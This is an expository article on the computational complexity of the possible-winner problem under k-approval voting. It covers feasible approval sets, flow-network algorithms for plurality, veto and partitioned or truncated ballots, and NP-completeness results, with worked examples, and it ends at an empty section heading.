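# The possible-winner problem under k-approval: deciding whether partial votes can be completed so that a given candidate wins

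## What does the possible-winner problem ask?

The possible-winner problem is to decide whether a particular candidate can still win an election in which some ballots are incomplete. One voter may have named only a favourite, another may have said only that she prefers one candidate to another, and a third may have ranked every candidate. The answer is yes if at least one way of completing the ballots makes the candidate win. Researchers in computational social choice, the field of computer science that studies collective decisions, care about the problem mostly because its difficulty varies so much with the voting rule. Under some rules a computer can solve it quickly even for a very large election, but under others nobody knows a quick method, and most experts doubt that one exists. The k-approval rules, in which each voter gives one point to each of k candidates, include both kinds.

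### Rankings and scoring rules

A ranking lists all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties. A positional scoring rule converts rankings into points using a scoring vector, which for m candidates is a row of m numbers that never increase from left to right. On each ballot, the candidate in first place receives the first number, the candidate in second place the second, and so on. The candidate with the highest total wins, and several candidates may tie for the highest total.

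The Borda rule uses the vector (m − 1, m − 2, …, 0), so each step up a ballot is worth one more point. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), and only first places count. Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), which gives a point to every candidate except the one in last place, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. The k-approval vector has k ones followed by zeros. Plurality is therefore k-approval with k = 1, and veto is k-approval with k = m − 1.

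Some everyday elections use k-approval. *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections* (Betzler and Dorn, 2009) mentions the election of a five-member board in which every voter gives one point to each of five candidates. k-approval differs from approval voting, where each voter approves as many candidates as she likes. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) gives some reasons why rules that reward a constant number of top places are popular: ranking a long list is impractical, voters often have no strong views below their top few, and a constant number makes repeated contests comparable when the number of candidates changes.

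### Partial votes and completions

A partial vote is a ballot that fixes the order of some pairs of candidates and leaves the other pairs undetermined. The fixed order is transitive, so a ballot that puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. A completion of a partial vote is a full ranking that agrees with everything the partial vote fixes. A completion of an election completes each vote independently of the others.

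*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example with three voters and the candidates a, b and c. Voter 1 says only that a is her favourite. Voter 2 says only that he prefers b to a. Voter 3 gives the full ranking c, a, b. Voter 1's ballot has two completions and voter 2's has three, so the election has six completions. The table lists the winners of each under plurality and 2-approval; Lang works out the plurality winners.

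| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Plurality | 2-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b and c tie | a |
| a, b, c | b, c, a | a, b and c tie | a, b and c tie |
| a, b, c | c, b, a | c | a, b and c tie |
| a, c, b | b, a, c | a, b and c tie | a |
| a, c, b | b, c, a | a, b and c tie | c |
| a, c, b | c, b, a | c | c |

The possible-winner problem takes as input a set of candidates, a list of partial votes, and one distinguished candidate, usually called c in the literature. The problem is to decide whether some completion of the votes makes c win.

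"Win" can mean being a co-winner, who may tie for first place, or a unique winner, who may not. In the table, b is a possible co-winner under plurality but not a possible unique winner, since b never does better than a three-way tie. The choice hardly matters for scoring rules, and Betzler and Dorn's results hold for both meanings. It does matter under plurality with runoff, where the two candidates with the most first places go on to a second round. For that rule, Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, found a fast algorithm for the co-winner version and proved the unique-winner version hard.

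A necessary winner is a candidate who wins in every completion. In the example, c is a necessary co-winner under plurality, because c is at least tied for first in all six rows, but no candidate is a necessary co-winner under 2-approval. A candidate c is a necessary unique winner exactly when no rival is a possible co-winner. So we can also use a fast method for finding possible co-winners to check whether c must win alone, by running it once for each rival.

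### Where the gaps come from

The most obvious reason for an incomplete ballot is that there are too many candidates to rank, as when the candidates are web pages or all the joint plans that a group of software agents might adopt. Political elections also produce incomplete ballots. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, describe the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House, a ranked-choice contest in which officials eliminate the weakest candidate and transfer that candidate's ballots to the next name on each. After officials eliminated Nick Begich, Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin by 91,265 votes to 86,044. But 11,262 voters had ranked only Begich, and if all of them had ranked Palin second, she would have won.

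McCune and Naber think it unlikely that all of them would have done so, but the definition of a possible winner allows any completion, however implausible. In their data on 1,070 Scottish local elections, filling in short ballots in proportion to the other voters' choices changed only 3.5% of seats. The answer also depends on the voting rule. Under 2-approval, the same Alaskan ballots give Begich 135,295 certain points from the first and second places that voters marked. Peltola can reach at most 127,423 and Palin at most 125,686, even if each gets every open second place that could go to her. Begich is therefore a necessary winner, however the 56,232 ballots with a single name are completed.

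Ballots may also be incomplete because preferences are still being collected. Preference elicitation means asking voters simple questions ("do you prefer a to b?") until the answers settle the result, which happens when there is a necessary winner. In the three-voter example under 2-approval, one more answer is enough. If voter 2 adds that he prefers a to c, only the first and fourth rows remain, and a wins both. Lang describes a procedure that asks all voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on until there is a necessary winner, which in practice saves a good deal of communication. Knowing the possible winners is also useful during elicitation. In a poll to fix a meeting date, for example, participants need to keep free only the dates that can still win.

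Late candidates leave more regular gaps, since every voter has ranked the old candidates and nobody has ranked the new one. This happens when a room becomes free and a date is added to the poll, or when another applicant turns up after the committee has ranked the first batch. In Lang's example, twelve voters use plurality, and a has five first places, b four and c three before a new candidate y joins. Candidate b can still win outright if two or three of a's supporters switch to y. Candidate c cannot win outright, because a would have to lose at least three supporters and b at least two, which would give y at least five votes to c's three.

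Finally, a voter may be unable or unwilling to compare two options. In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang distinguish a voter who refuses to compare options from one who has a full ranking that others do not yet know. They argue that considering all completions fits the second case better. This seems right, because a voter with no opinion has no true ranking that a completion could match.

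### What it means for the problem to be hard

One could answer the question by trying every completion, but this is practical only for a few voters. A voter who has not ranked any of ten candidates could have any of 3,628,800 rankings, and ten such voters together have about 4 × 10^65 completions. Computer scientists ask instead whether an algorithm exists that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some constant power of the size of the input. Such algorithms are informally called fast or quick. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have one.

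The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes longer. The possible-winner problem under k-approval is in NP because a completion in which c wins is such a proof. A computer first checks that each completed ballot respects every pair the partial vote fixes, which takes at most m(m − 1)/2 comparisons per voter. Then it gives one point to each ballot's top k candidates and checks that no rival has more points than c (or as many, in the unique-winner version). The same argument works for any rule whose winners a computer can determine quickly. Under some rules, such as Dodgson's, finding the winner is hard even when every vote is complete.

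A no answer has no such obvious proof, because it means that no completion makes c win. The necessary-winner problem is the reverse, since one completion in which c loses proves a no answer.

In the *Computational Complexity* blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses a social network to explain what it means for a problem to be hard. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but finding one seems to require something close to trying every group of 300, and nobody knows a significantly faster way. The same is true of colouring a map with three colours so that neighbours differ, finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, finding values that make a logical formula true, and tens of thousands of other problems.

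A polynomial-time reduction is a fast translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a fast algorithm for B gives one for A, because we can translate any instance of A and solve the result. It follows that if A is hard, B is hard as well. To show that the possible-winner problem is hard, one therefore has to translate a problem already known to be hard into instances of the possible-winner problem, not the other way around. A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would put all of NP in P.

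Whether P equals NP is still open. Fortnow, writing on December 3, 2026, ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. An NP-completeness theorem therefore rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Even then, not every instance has to be hard, and Fortnow points out that programs could still work well on the instances people care about.

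Hardness also depends on which quantities can grow. The standard setting, assumed from here on unless otherwise noted, has unweighted votes (every ballot counts the same), a constant k, and no limit on the number of voters or candidates. With unweighted votes and a constant number of candidates, a fast algorithm exists for every rule whose winners can be computed quickly. Veto is a separate case because its k, which is m − 1, grows with the number of candidates m.

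### The 2005 claim and its correction

Konczak and Lang posed the problem in 2005, along with the necessary-winner problem, and claimed a fast algorithm for all positional scoring rules. The algorithm computes the highest and lowest totals each candidate can get in any completion. This is easy because a candidate's highest possible place on a ballot depends only on how many others the ballot fixes above her, and her lowest only on how many it fixes below. The algorithm then declares c a possible winner if c's highest total is at least as high as each rival's lowest total.

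The test can wrongly pass c because the rivals' worst totals need not all occur in the same completion. Ballots from Konczak and Lang's own paper, with the candidates renamed, show this. Under plurality, p voters put c first, and another q voters rank a above b above c and say nothing about d. Candidate c's best total is p. The worst total for a is zero, because d could come first on all q ballots, and the worst total for d is zero, because a could. The test therefore passes c for every p and q. But each of those q ballots must give its point to a or d, so one of them gets at least q/2 points. With p = 1 and q = 3, a or d has at least two points and c has one, so c cannot win. Candidate c is a possible co-winner exactly when 2p ≥ q.

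Konczak and Lang had noticed this problem with another rule, maximin, which scores candidates by their worst head-to-head result, but they missed that it also affects scoring rules. They noted in a footnote that there may be no single completion that gives one candidate her minimum score and another her maximum, and left maximin for later work.

Their test for necessary winners, which compares c's worst total with each rival's best, can fail on a smaller example. Take 2-approval with candidates c, w, x and y. Two voters rank them in that order, and a third says only that c is above w. Candidate c's worst total is 2 and w's best is 3, so the test rejects c. But w can be in the third voter's top two only if c is too, so w never overtakes c. Since x and y get at most one point each, c is a necessary co-winner.

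This second error could be fixed. To show that c is not a necessary winner, an algorithm only needs to find one rival who scores higher than c in some completion. It can therefore test each rival w in turn, completing each ballot separately to maximize w's score minus c's. If a ballot ranks c above w, Xia and Conitzer place between them only the candidates that the ballot forces there, then try this block at each possible position in the ranking and keep the one that is best for w. The result is a correct, fast algorithm for necessary winners under every positional scoring rule. The same approach does not work for possible winners in general, because no rival may beat c in the chosen completion, and a point withheld from one rival goes to another.

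Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Determining possible and necessary winners under common voting rules given partial orders*, the conference version of the later article, showed that the original claim could not be repaired. They proved the possible-winner problem NP-complete for a class of scoring rules that includes Borda. Their condition requires a scoring vector with several successive drops in value, and a k-approval vector drops only once, from one to zero, so k-approval remained unsettled. The following year, Betzler and Dorn proved the problem NP-complete under k-approval for every constant k of 2 or more. Plurality and veto do have fast algorithms, but the 2005 algorithm is not one of them.

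## What does it take to complete a ballot under k-approval?

A completion ranks every candidate, but k-approval scores depend only on which candidates fill the top k places. It is therefore enough to consider which k candidates each voter might approve. For a voter who has ranked none of ten candidates, there are 45 possible pairs under 2-approval, compared with about 3.6 million full rankings. Ten such voters still have about 3.4 × 10^16 joint choices, so trying them all is impractical.

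### Feasible approval sets

A set of k candidates is a feasible approval set for a partial vote if it fills the top k places in some completion of that vote. We can check this without building any rankings, because the set is feasible exactly when it contains every candidate that the partial vote ranks above at least one of its members.

The condition is necessary because if the ballot fixes y above x, then y is above x in every completion, so x cannot be in the top k without y. It is also sufficient. Given a set of k candidates that meets the condition, we can rank its members first and everyone else after them, ordering each group in any way that agrees with the ballot. Such orders always exist because we can keep choosing a candidate who has nobody left above her. The resulting ranking could contradict the ballot only if the ballot put an outsider above a member of the set, which the condition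 excludes.

It follows that a candidate can get a point from a ballot exactly when the partial ballot ranks fewer than k others above her. If it ranks k or more above her, she cannot be in the top k. If it ranks fewer, we can build a top k that includes her by starting with her and everyone ranked above her, then adding others one at a time until there are k, with each candidate added only after everyone ranked above them.

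Betzler's *On Problem Kernels for Possible Winner Determination Under the k-Approval Protocol* gives an example with ten candidates under 3-approval. The partial vote ranks a above b above d above x, and a above h. It also ranks e and g above f, and f above y above c. Of the 120 sets of three candidates, only eight can take the top three positions: {a, b, d}, {a, b, h}, {a, b, e}, {a, b, g}, {a, h, e}, {a, h, g}, {a, e, g} and {e, f, g}. Any completion that gives d a point also gives a and b a point. Candidates x, y and c each have at least three others above them, so no completion gives them a point.

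### Placing c as high as possible

The distinguished candidate c should get a point on every ballot where the partial vote allows it. This needs a proof, because placing c in the top k also places there every rival whom the partial vote ranks above her.

Suppose c wins in some completion, but one ballot leaves her outside the top k even though it fixes fewer than k candidates above her. Let S be the set of candidates this ballot approves in the completion, and let L be the set of candidates it fixes above c. We add c and all of L to S. The enlarged set still contains everyone the ballot fixes above any member, but it has more than k members. We then remove candidates other than c and the members of L one at a time, always choosing someone with no remaining member fixed below her. Such a candidate exists as long as anyone besides c and L is left, since anyone fixed above c or a member of L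 is also in L. Because c and L together have at most k members, we can stop when exactly k remain.

The result is a feasible approval set that contains c. Compared with S, it gives c one more point, each member of L at most one more, and no one else any more. No rival's lead over c grows, so c still wins, and wins alone if she did before. Repeating this on every such ballot gives a completion in which c wins with the highest score she can have.

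Suppose a 3-approval ballot fixes only p above c and x above y, and c wins in a completion where this ballot approves {x, y, z}. Approving c requires approving p, so we add both and remove y and z, which leaves {c, p, x}. Then c and p each gain a point, x's score stays the same, and y and z each lose a point, so c still wins.

The argument covers only ballots on which c can reach the top k. If a 2-approval ballot fixes a and b above c, she cannot score on it, but raising her to third place would force a and b into the top two, and one of them might then beat her. She should therefore not be raised on such ballots. Betzler's version of the rule has the same restriction for the same reason.

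Under other scoring rules, placing c as high as possible can be a mistake. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (Kenig, 2018) gives a counterexample for the scoring vector (3, 1, 1, 0), shown here with the letters changed. Two voters rank c, a, x, y, two rank a, c, x, y, and a fifth says only that a is above c. The first four ballots give c and a eight points each. If the fifth voter puts a first and c second, a beats c by 11 to 9. If she ranks x, a, c, y instead, c still gets one point, but a also gets only one, and they tie at 9. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a heuristic for general scoring rules that puts c in the lowest place that still earns her best score. Under k-approval it makes no difference which of the top k places c takes, because the approval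 set is the same.

### Maximum partial scores

Placing c this way settles her total, which is one point for each complete vote that approves her plus one for each partial vote that ranks fewer than k candidates above her. Betzler and Dorn define a rival's maximum partial score as the most points she may take from the partial votes without defeating c. If c only has to be a co-winner, this is c's total minus the points the rival already has from complete votes. If c has to win alone, it is one less. If this number is negative for any rival, c cannot win.

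The possible-winner problem under k-approval amounts to choosing one feasible approval set for each partial vote, with c in it wherever possible, so that no rival appears in more of the chosen sets than her maximum partial score allows. When k = 1, each set is a single candidate, and a network-flow algorithm can solve the problem.

A rival whose maximum partial score is at least the number of partial votes can never stop c from winning, so she can fill a place wherever the ballot permits. A rival whose maximum is zero must stay out of every chosen set, and so must any candidate ranked below her on the same ballot. If there are t partial votes and c takes p points from them, the rivals must take the other kt − p points, so their maximums must sum to at least that many. Chakraborty and colleagues use a related check to discard some candidates before any search. With n voters and m candidates,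 the average score under k-approval is kn/m, and a candidate whose best possible total is below this cannot win because some other candidate always has at least the average.

The problem would be easy if voters could approve up to k candidates instead of exactly k. Every ballot that can give c a point would then approve c and the candidates fixed above her, and every other ballot would approve nobody. No other completion is better for c against any rival, so checking the scores once answers the question. Betzler notes that this version has a polynomial-time algorithm. Under k-approval, each ballot must give out exactly k points, so any points that do not go to c or the candidates fixed above her must go to other candidates.

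The model in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) also lets voters choose how many candidates to approve. Each voter has approved some candidates, rejected others and given a partial order over the rest. If she approves one of the rest, she must also approve everyone she prefers to that candidate. This is the same condition as for feasible approval sets, without the fixed size. The shortcut just described works in this model when there is a single winner. With a committee of two or more, approving far enough down a ballot to include one member can put a rival ahead of another member. Imber and colleagues show that deciding whether a given committee can win is then NP-complete, even if every voter has fully ranked her undecided candidates and only the cutoff is open.

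### An election with five votes

Consider an election with five candidates, a, b, c, d and e, and k = 2. Three complete votes approve {c, a}, {c, b} and {d, e}. Two identical partial votes rank a above b, d above e, and all four above c, but leave open how a and b compare with d and e.

Candidate c has two points from the complete votes and cannot get another, since both partial votes put four candidates above her. Each rival has one point, so for c to be a co-winner, each can gain at most one more from the partial votes.

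Each partial vote has six completions, the six ways of merging the order a, b with the order d, e while keeping c last. Only three approval sets are feasible. One completion gives {a, b}, one gives {d, e}, and the other four give {a, d}. The remaining pairs of rivals are infeasible because each includes b without a or e without d. The table shows how many of the 36 joint completions produce each combination of sets, and who wins.

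| First partial vote | Second approves {a, b} | Second approves {a, d} | Second approves {d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves {a, b} | 1: a and b tie | 4: a wins | 1: all five tie |
| approves {a, d} | 4: a wins | 16: a and d tie | 4: d wins |
| approves {d, e} | 1: all five tie | 4: d wins | 1: d and e tie |

Candidate c is a co-winner in two of the 36 completions. The two partial votes give four points to the four rivals, and each rival can gain at most one without beating c, so each must get exactly one. The two approval sets therefore cannot overlap, and the only feasible sets that don't overlap are {a, b} and {d, e}. c cannot co-win if either voter approves {a, d}, the set most completions produce, because the other voter would then have to approve {b, e}, which is not feasible. c cannot win alone, because no rival could then gain any points, and the two votes must give them four.

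Each ballot is easy to complete on its own. One voter must approve {a, b} and the other {d, e}, but it doesn't matter which voter approves which set. Changing one set into the other one candidate at a time requires passing through {a, d}. With a third partial vote of the same kind, c could not win, because the rivals would receive six points but have room for only four. Candidate c would still pass Konczak and Lang's 2005 test, because each rival could be held to one point when considered separately.

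### Why a necessary winner is easier to find

The necessary-winner method of Xia and Conitzer, which tests the rivals one at a time, becomes very short under k-approval. Fix a rival w, and for each ballot find the largest possible value of w's points minus c's:

- It is +1 if w can be in the top k, c can be outside it, and the ballot does not fix c above w.
- It is −1 if c is in every feasible approval set and w is in none.
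- It is 0 in all other cases.

Counting is enough to check these conditions. Candidate w can be in the top k if the ballot fixes fewer than k others above her. Candidate c can be outside it if at least k others are not fixed below her. When both hold and c is not fixed above w, a single completion can achieve both. To construct it, we start with everyone except c and the candidates fixed below her. This group includes w and everyone fixed above her. We then remove candidates from the bottom until k remain, keeping w and those fixed above her. When the ballot does fix c above w, w gets a point only if c does too, so the difference cannot be positive.

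Adding these values over all ballots gives the largest lead that w can have over c. A single completion achieves this lead, because each ballot can be completed independently. So c is a necessary co-winner exactly when no rival's sum is above zero, and a necessary unique winner exactly when every rival's sum is below zero.

In the five-vote example, with a as the rival of c, the complete votes contribute 0, −1 and 0, and the partial votes contribute +1 each, so the sum is +1. Candidate a can beat c by three points to two, so c is not a necessary winner. With b as the rival of a, the complete votes contribute −1, +1 and 0, and the partial votes contribute 0 because both rank a above b. The sum is 0, so b can tie with a but never pass her. Candidate a is still not a necessary winner, because the same calculation shows that d can lead a by two points.

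Chakraborty and colleagues speed the method up in practice by first comparing the candidates' best possible totals. A candidate cannot be a necessary winner if a rival has a higher best total, because that rival would beat her in some completion. In the example, this eliminates c, since each rival can reach three points and c only two. For each remaining candidate, they test the strongest rivals first, because the search ends once they find one who can beat her.

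Testing rivals one at a time does not work for possible winners, because c must hold off all of them in the same completion. In the example, both partial votes can approve {d, e} to keep the scores of a and b down, or {a, b} to keep those of d and e down, but either choice gives two rivals three points. The two ballots have to spread their approvals across the rivals, so the best set for one depends on the set chosen for the other.

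The necessary-winner question is no longer easy when it, too, involves several rivals at once. In *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners*, Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) ask whether c always finishes among the top q candidates. The answer is no only if q rivals finish ahead of c in a single completion. When q is part of the input, they prove the question coNP-complete even under plurality, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose no answers have quickly checkable proofs.

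Their proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding, given 3q people and a list of three-person teams, whether some q of the teams include everybody exactly once. Imber and Kimelfeld make each team a candidate and each person a voter, who may put first only a team she belongs to. Three further voters put c first, and c loses all ties. A team can get at most three first places, so it finishes ahead of c only if all its members choose it. Candidate c therefore drops out of the top q exactly when q teams are each chosen by all their members, and such teams cannot share anyone. It is easy to check whether a single team can finish ahead of c, so the difficulty lies in finding q teams that can do so together. When q is a constant, they show that deciding whether c can be kept out of the top q takes polynomial time under k-approval as well as plurality.

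## When can the question be answered quickly?

The question can always be answered quickly when the number of candidates is fixed. When the number can grow, whether a quick answer exists depends on the voting rule or the form of the ballots. The same kind of algorithm solves most of the easy cases. It treats points as a flow from ballots to candidates and checks whether every point can be assigned while the given candidate still wins.

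A flow network consists of junctions connected by one-way pipes, each with a capacity, the most it can carry. Flow enters at a junction called the source and leaves at one called the sink. At every other junction, as much flows out as flows in. The maximum-flow problem is to find the most that can flow from the source to the sink. T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross posed it in 1954 as a simplified model of Soviet railway traffic, and Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson devised the first algorithm for it a year later.

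The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm starts with empty pipes. It looks for a route from source to sink with room to spare, sends as much along it as will fit, and repeats until no such route remains. A route may also run backwards along a pipe that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow and sends it elsewhere. If all capacities are whole numbers, every step sends a whole amount, so the final flow in every pipe is a whole number. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) state this as the flow integrality theorem, and the voting algorithms depend on it.

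### Plurality

Betzler and Dorn begin by putting c first on every ballot that allows it, which settles c's score. Each remaining ballot must put some rival first, and they build a network to find out whether the rivals can share these first places without any of them beating c. It has three layers of pipes:

- from the source to each remaining ballot, with capacity 1;
- from each ballot to every rival who can come first on it, with capacity 1;
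- from each rival to the sink, with a capacity equal to the most first places she may have.

Because this network includes both the remaining complete ballots and the partial ones, the last capacity is the same for every rival. It is c's score if c only has to be a co-winner, and one less if c has to win alone. We could also leave out the complete ballots and use each rival's maximum partial score as her capacity. With either network, c is a possible winner exactly when the maximum flow equals the number of ballots in that network.

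If c wins in some completion, we can send one unit through each ballot to the rival it ranks first and on to the sink. No rival has too many first places, so no pipe overflows. Conversely, if a flow of the full size exists, then by the integrality theorem there is one with a whole number of units in every pipe, so each ballot's unit goes to a single rival. We rank that rival first and order everyone else in any way the ballot allows. We need the theorem because a maximum flow can also send half a unit from a ballot to a and half to b, which corresponds to no ranking.

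Suppose five voters are choosing among candidates a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks c, a, b. Voter 2 says only that a is above b. Voters 3 and 4 each put a and b above c but don't compare a with b. Voter 5 says only that a is her favourite. Voter 2 puts nothing above c, so we can place c first on that ballot, which gives c two points in total. Voters 3 and 4 can each give their point to a or b, while voter 5 can give hers only to a.

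For c to be a co-winner, a and b may each have at most two first places. Suppose the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm first sends ballots 3 and 4 to a, which fills a and leaves no direct route for ballot 5. The algorithm can still send a unit from ballot 5 to a, backwards from a to ballot 4, and from there to b and the sink. This moves ballot 4 from a to b, which makes room for ballot 5. All three ballots are now assigned, and c ties with a at two points each. For c to win alone, a and b may each have at most one first place. That leaves room for only two of the three ballots, so c cannot be a unique winner.

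A no answer also has a short proof under plurality. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal cuts the source off from the sink. In this network, c therefore cannot win exactly when some group of ballots outnumbers the total capacity of the rivals who can come first on them. In the example, ballots 3, 4 and 5 form such a group, because only a and b can come first on them and their total capacity is 2. The same test gives the condition found earlier, 2p ≥ q, for the election that Konczak and Lang's 2005 algorithm failed on, since the q ballots can go only to a or d, which may have p first places each.

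For n ballots and m candidates the network has at most nm + m − 1 pipes, so it is not much bigger than the election. *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) describes an algorithm by van den Brand, Chen, Kyng and colleagues that finds a whole-number maximum flow in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of pipes.

The same question comes up in baseball when fans want to know whether a team can still finish first. We can assume the team wins all its remaining games. Every other remaining game gives a win to one of two teams, just as ballots 3 and 4 each give a point to a or b. A rival's capacity is the most games it can still win without finishing above the team in question.

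### Veto

Under veto, every candidate on a ballot gets a point except the one in last place, so Betzler and Dorn assign last places instead of first places. Candidate c has to come last only on partial ballots that already rank everyone else above c. If there are L of these, each rival must come last on at least L ballots for c to be a co-winner, or at least L + 1 for c to win alone.

The network now runs from candidates to ballots. The pipe from the source to each rival has capacity equal to the number of last places she needs. A pipe of capacity 1 joins her to each ballot on which she can come last, meaning that the ballot ranks nobody below her and does not force c into last place. Each ballot has a pipe of capacity 1 to the sink, since it has only one last place. Candidate c is a possible winner exactly when the flow can fill every pipe out of the source. If a ballot carries no flow,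 any eligible rival can come last on it, because an extra last place only lowers her score.

If no ballot forces c into last place, c is a possible co-winner. If L of the n ballots do, c can be a co-winner only if each of the m − 1 rivals is last on at least L of the other n − L ballots. This is impossible when L > n/m.

The five voters above make c a possible co-winner under plurality but not under veto, which is the same as 2-approval when there are three candidates. Voters 3 and 4 put c last, so c can be a co-winner only if a and b each come last on at least two of the other three ballots, which is impossible. In fact, a cannot come last on any of those three, so a gets all five possible points and c gets three.

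### Why the same network fails when k is 2

The same approach does not work under 2-approval if we simply let two units flow through each ballot. The network can limit each ballot to one point per candidate, but it cannot require that b gets a point only if a does.

In an election with candidates a, b, c, d and e, three complete votes approve {c, a}, {c, d} and {a, d}, so a, c and d have two points each. One partial vote ranks a above b, d above e, and all four above c. Candidates b and e can each reach the top two on this ballot, and neither has any points yet, so the network can send one unit to each, which would mean that c can tie for first place. But b can be in the top two only if a is, and e only if d is. Every completion therefore gives a point to a or d, who then has three points and beats c.

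This problem does not arise under plurality because each ballot awards only one point, and a candidate who must be ranked below another cannot receive it. It also does not arise for larger k if no ballot makes one candidate's point depend on another's.

### Ballots that rank groups

A partitioned ballot ranks groups of candidates completely but leaves the order inside each group open. In one of Kenig's examples, someone who rates films from one to five stars ranks five groups but does not order films with the same rating. In another, an online shop sorts products by what a customer did with them, with purchased products first, then those left in the shopping cart, those bookmarked and those only viewed.

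On such a ballot, the kth place falls in exactly one group. Suppose the groups above it contain h candidates and the group itself contains g. The h candidates above each get a point, and those below get none. Any k − h of the group's g members can receive the remaining points, one each, so a flow can represent every possible outcome.

The distinguished candidate c should again go as high as possible, which means to the top of her group. Kenig proves that when the ballots are partitioned, under any positional scoring rule, this never rules out a win for c that was otherwise possible. Take any completion in which c wins, and swap c with the candidate at the top of her group. The new ranking is still consistent with the ballot, c's score does not fall, the other candidate's score does not rise, and no other score changes. The earlier counterexample with the scoring vector (3, 1, 1, 0) does not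 contradict this, because its fifth ballot specified only that a was above c and so was not partitioned.

Kenig illustrates the algorithm with six partitioned ballots under 2-approval. The table shows which points on each ballot are fixed once c is placed at the top of her group, and which rivals can take any remaining point.

| Ballot | Settled points | Who can take the remaining point |
|---|---|---|
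| {b, c, d, e} above {a} | c | b, d or e |
| {b, c, d} above {a, e} | c | b or d |
| {b, e} above {a, c, d} | b, e | none left |
| {b, d} above {a, c, e} | b, d | none left |
| {c, d, e} above {a, b} | c | d or e |
| {c} above {a, b, d, e} | c | a, b, d or e |

Candidate c has four points, so to win alone, c needs every rival to finish with at most three. Candidate b already has two and can take one more, d and e can take two more each, and a can take three. The four remaining points can be assigned within these limits if the first and fifth ballots give theirs to e, the second to d and the last to a. The final scores are then four for c, three for e, two each for b and d, and one for a.

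In Kenig's own network, the flow represents the points that rivals must lose instead of those they gain. Here b could get at most five points, d five and e four, so they must lose at least two, two and one. The source sends these amounts to the rivals. Each rival has a pipe of capacity 1 to every ballot where her group contains the second place. The pipe from a ballot to the sink has a capacity equal to the number of places in that group below second place, which is three on the last ballot. All five units reach the sink, so c can win alone.

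The method works for every k, including values that grow with the number of candidates, such as half of them. Kenig also shows that it works for the scoring vector (2, 1, …, 1, 0), under which the problem is NP-complete for general partial votes. As under k-approval, no rival can lose more than one point on a partitioned ballot when c is at the top of her group. However, Kenig proves that the problem stays NP-complete for partitioned ballots under every rule with at least four distinct scores, including Borda.

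Easy ballots can leave far more open than hard ones. Kenig (2019), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem with Partitioned Preferences*, points out that Xia and Conitzer's hardness proof for k-approval needs only four undetermined pairs on each ballot, while a partitioned ballot can have any number. A voter who has said nothing about ten candidates leaves all 45 pairs undetermined, yet her ballot is partitioned, with a single group. (Ballots with at most three undetermined pairs are easy for a different reason.)

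### Truncated ballots

Many voters rank only their favourites. In *Campaigns for Lazy Voters*, Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues (2012) call such a ballot top-truncated and assume that the voter prefers every candidate she ranked to every candidate she left out. A bottom-truncated ballot ranks only the candidates the voter likes least, and a doubly-truncated ballot ranks some at the top and some at the bottom but leaves those in the middle unranked.

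All three are partitioned ballots, because each ranked candidate is a group of one and the unranked candidates form one larger group. Kenig's theorem covers them, but Baumeister and colleagues had already proved in 2012 that the problem is easy for truncated ballots under k-approval. Their algorithm also uses a flow, and it counts the points that rivals gain.

The two algorithms give the same answer, though their networks can carry different amounts of flow. Suppose a 3-approval ballot ranks only x, and the other candidates are c, p, q, r and s. Both algorithms put c second. Baumeister and colleagues then allow one unit of flow through the ballot, because third place gives one more point to p, q, r or s. Kenig's network allows three units, because three of those four candidates must miss out on that point. If the ballot had ranked three or more candidates, neither network would allow any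 flow through it, because its points would already be settled.

Under 2-approval, top-truncated ballots can be handled without a flow. If a voter ranked only one candidate and it isn't c, we put c second, which settles the ballot. If a voter ranked nobody or only c, we give c one point, and the other point can go to any rival. So if no rival is already ahead of c, c can win exactly when there are no more of these open ballots than points the rivals can take in total without beating c. Suppose there are 40 open ballots, and the three rivals can take 10, 12 and 15 more points without beating c. That is 37 points in all, so c cannot win.

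The possible-winner question does not suit every election with short ballots. Baumeister and colleagues consider elections that require full rankings, where a voter who cares about only three candidates may rank the rest arbitrarily. Other elections count short ballots as submitted. Some Slovenian elections, for example, use the Borda rule and give unranked candidates no points. In such an election, someone campaigning for c should persuade every voter who left her out to add her, since this takes no points from her and gives none to her rivals.

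The same algorithm handles completely empty ballots, the most extreme case, so a coalition of manipulators who have yet to vote can use it to find out quickly whether they can make c win under k-approval.

A short ballot does not count as truncated if the voter might prefer an unranked candidate to a ranked one. Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020), in *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, give the example of a viewer who ranks only the films she has seen from a given year, though her favourite might be one she has not seen. If she ranks a above b and has not seen x, her top two could be {a, b} or {a, x} but not {b, x}, so again b can get a point only if a does. Chakraborty and Kolaitis prove that the problem is NP-complete for such ballots under k-approval for every constant k ≥ 2.

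### Voters on a line

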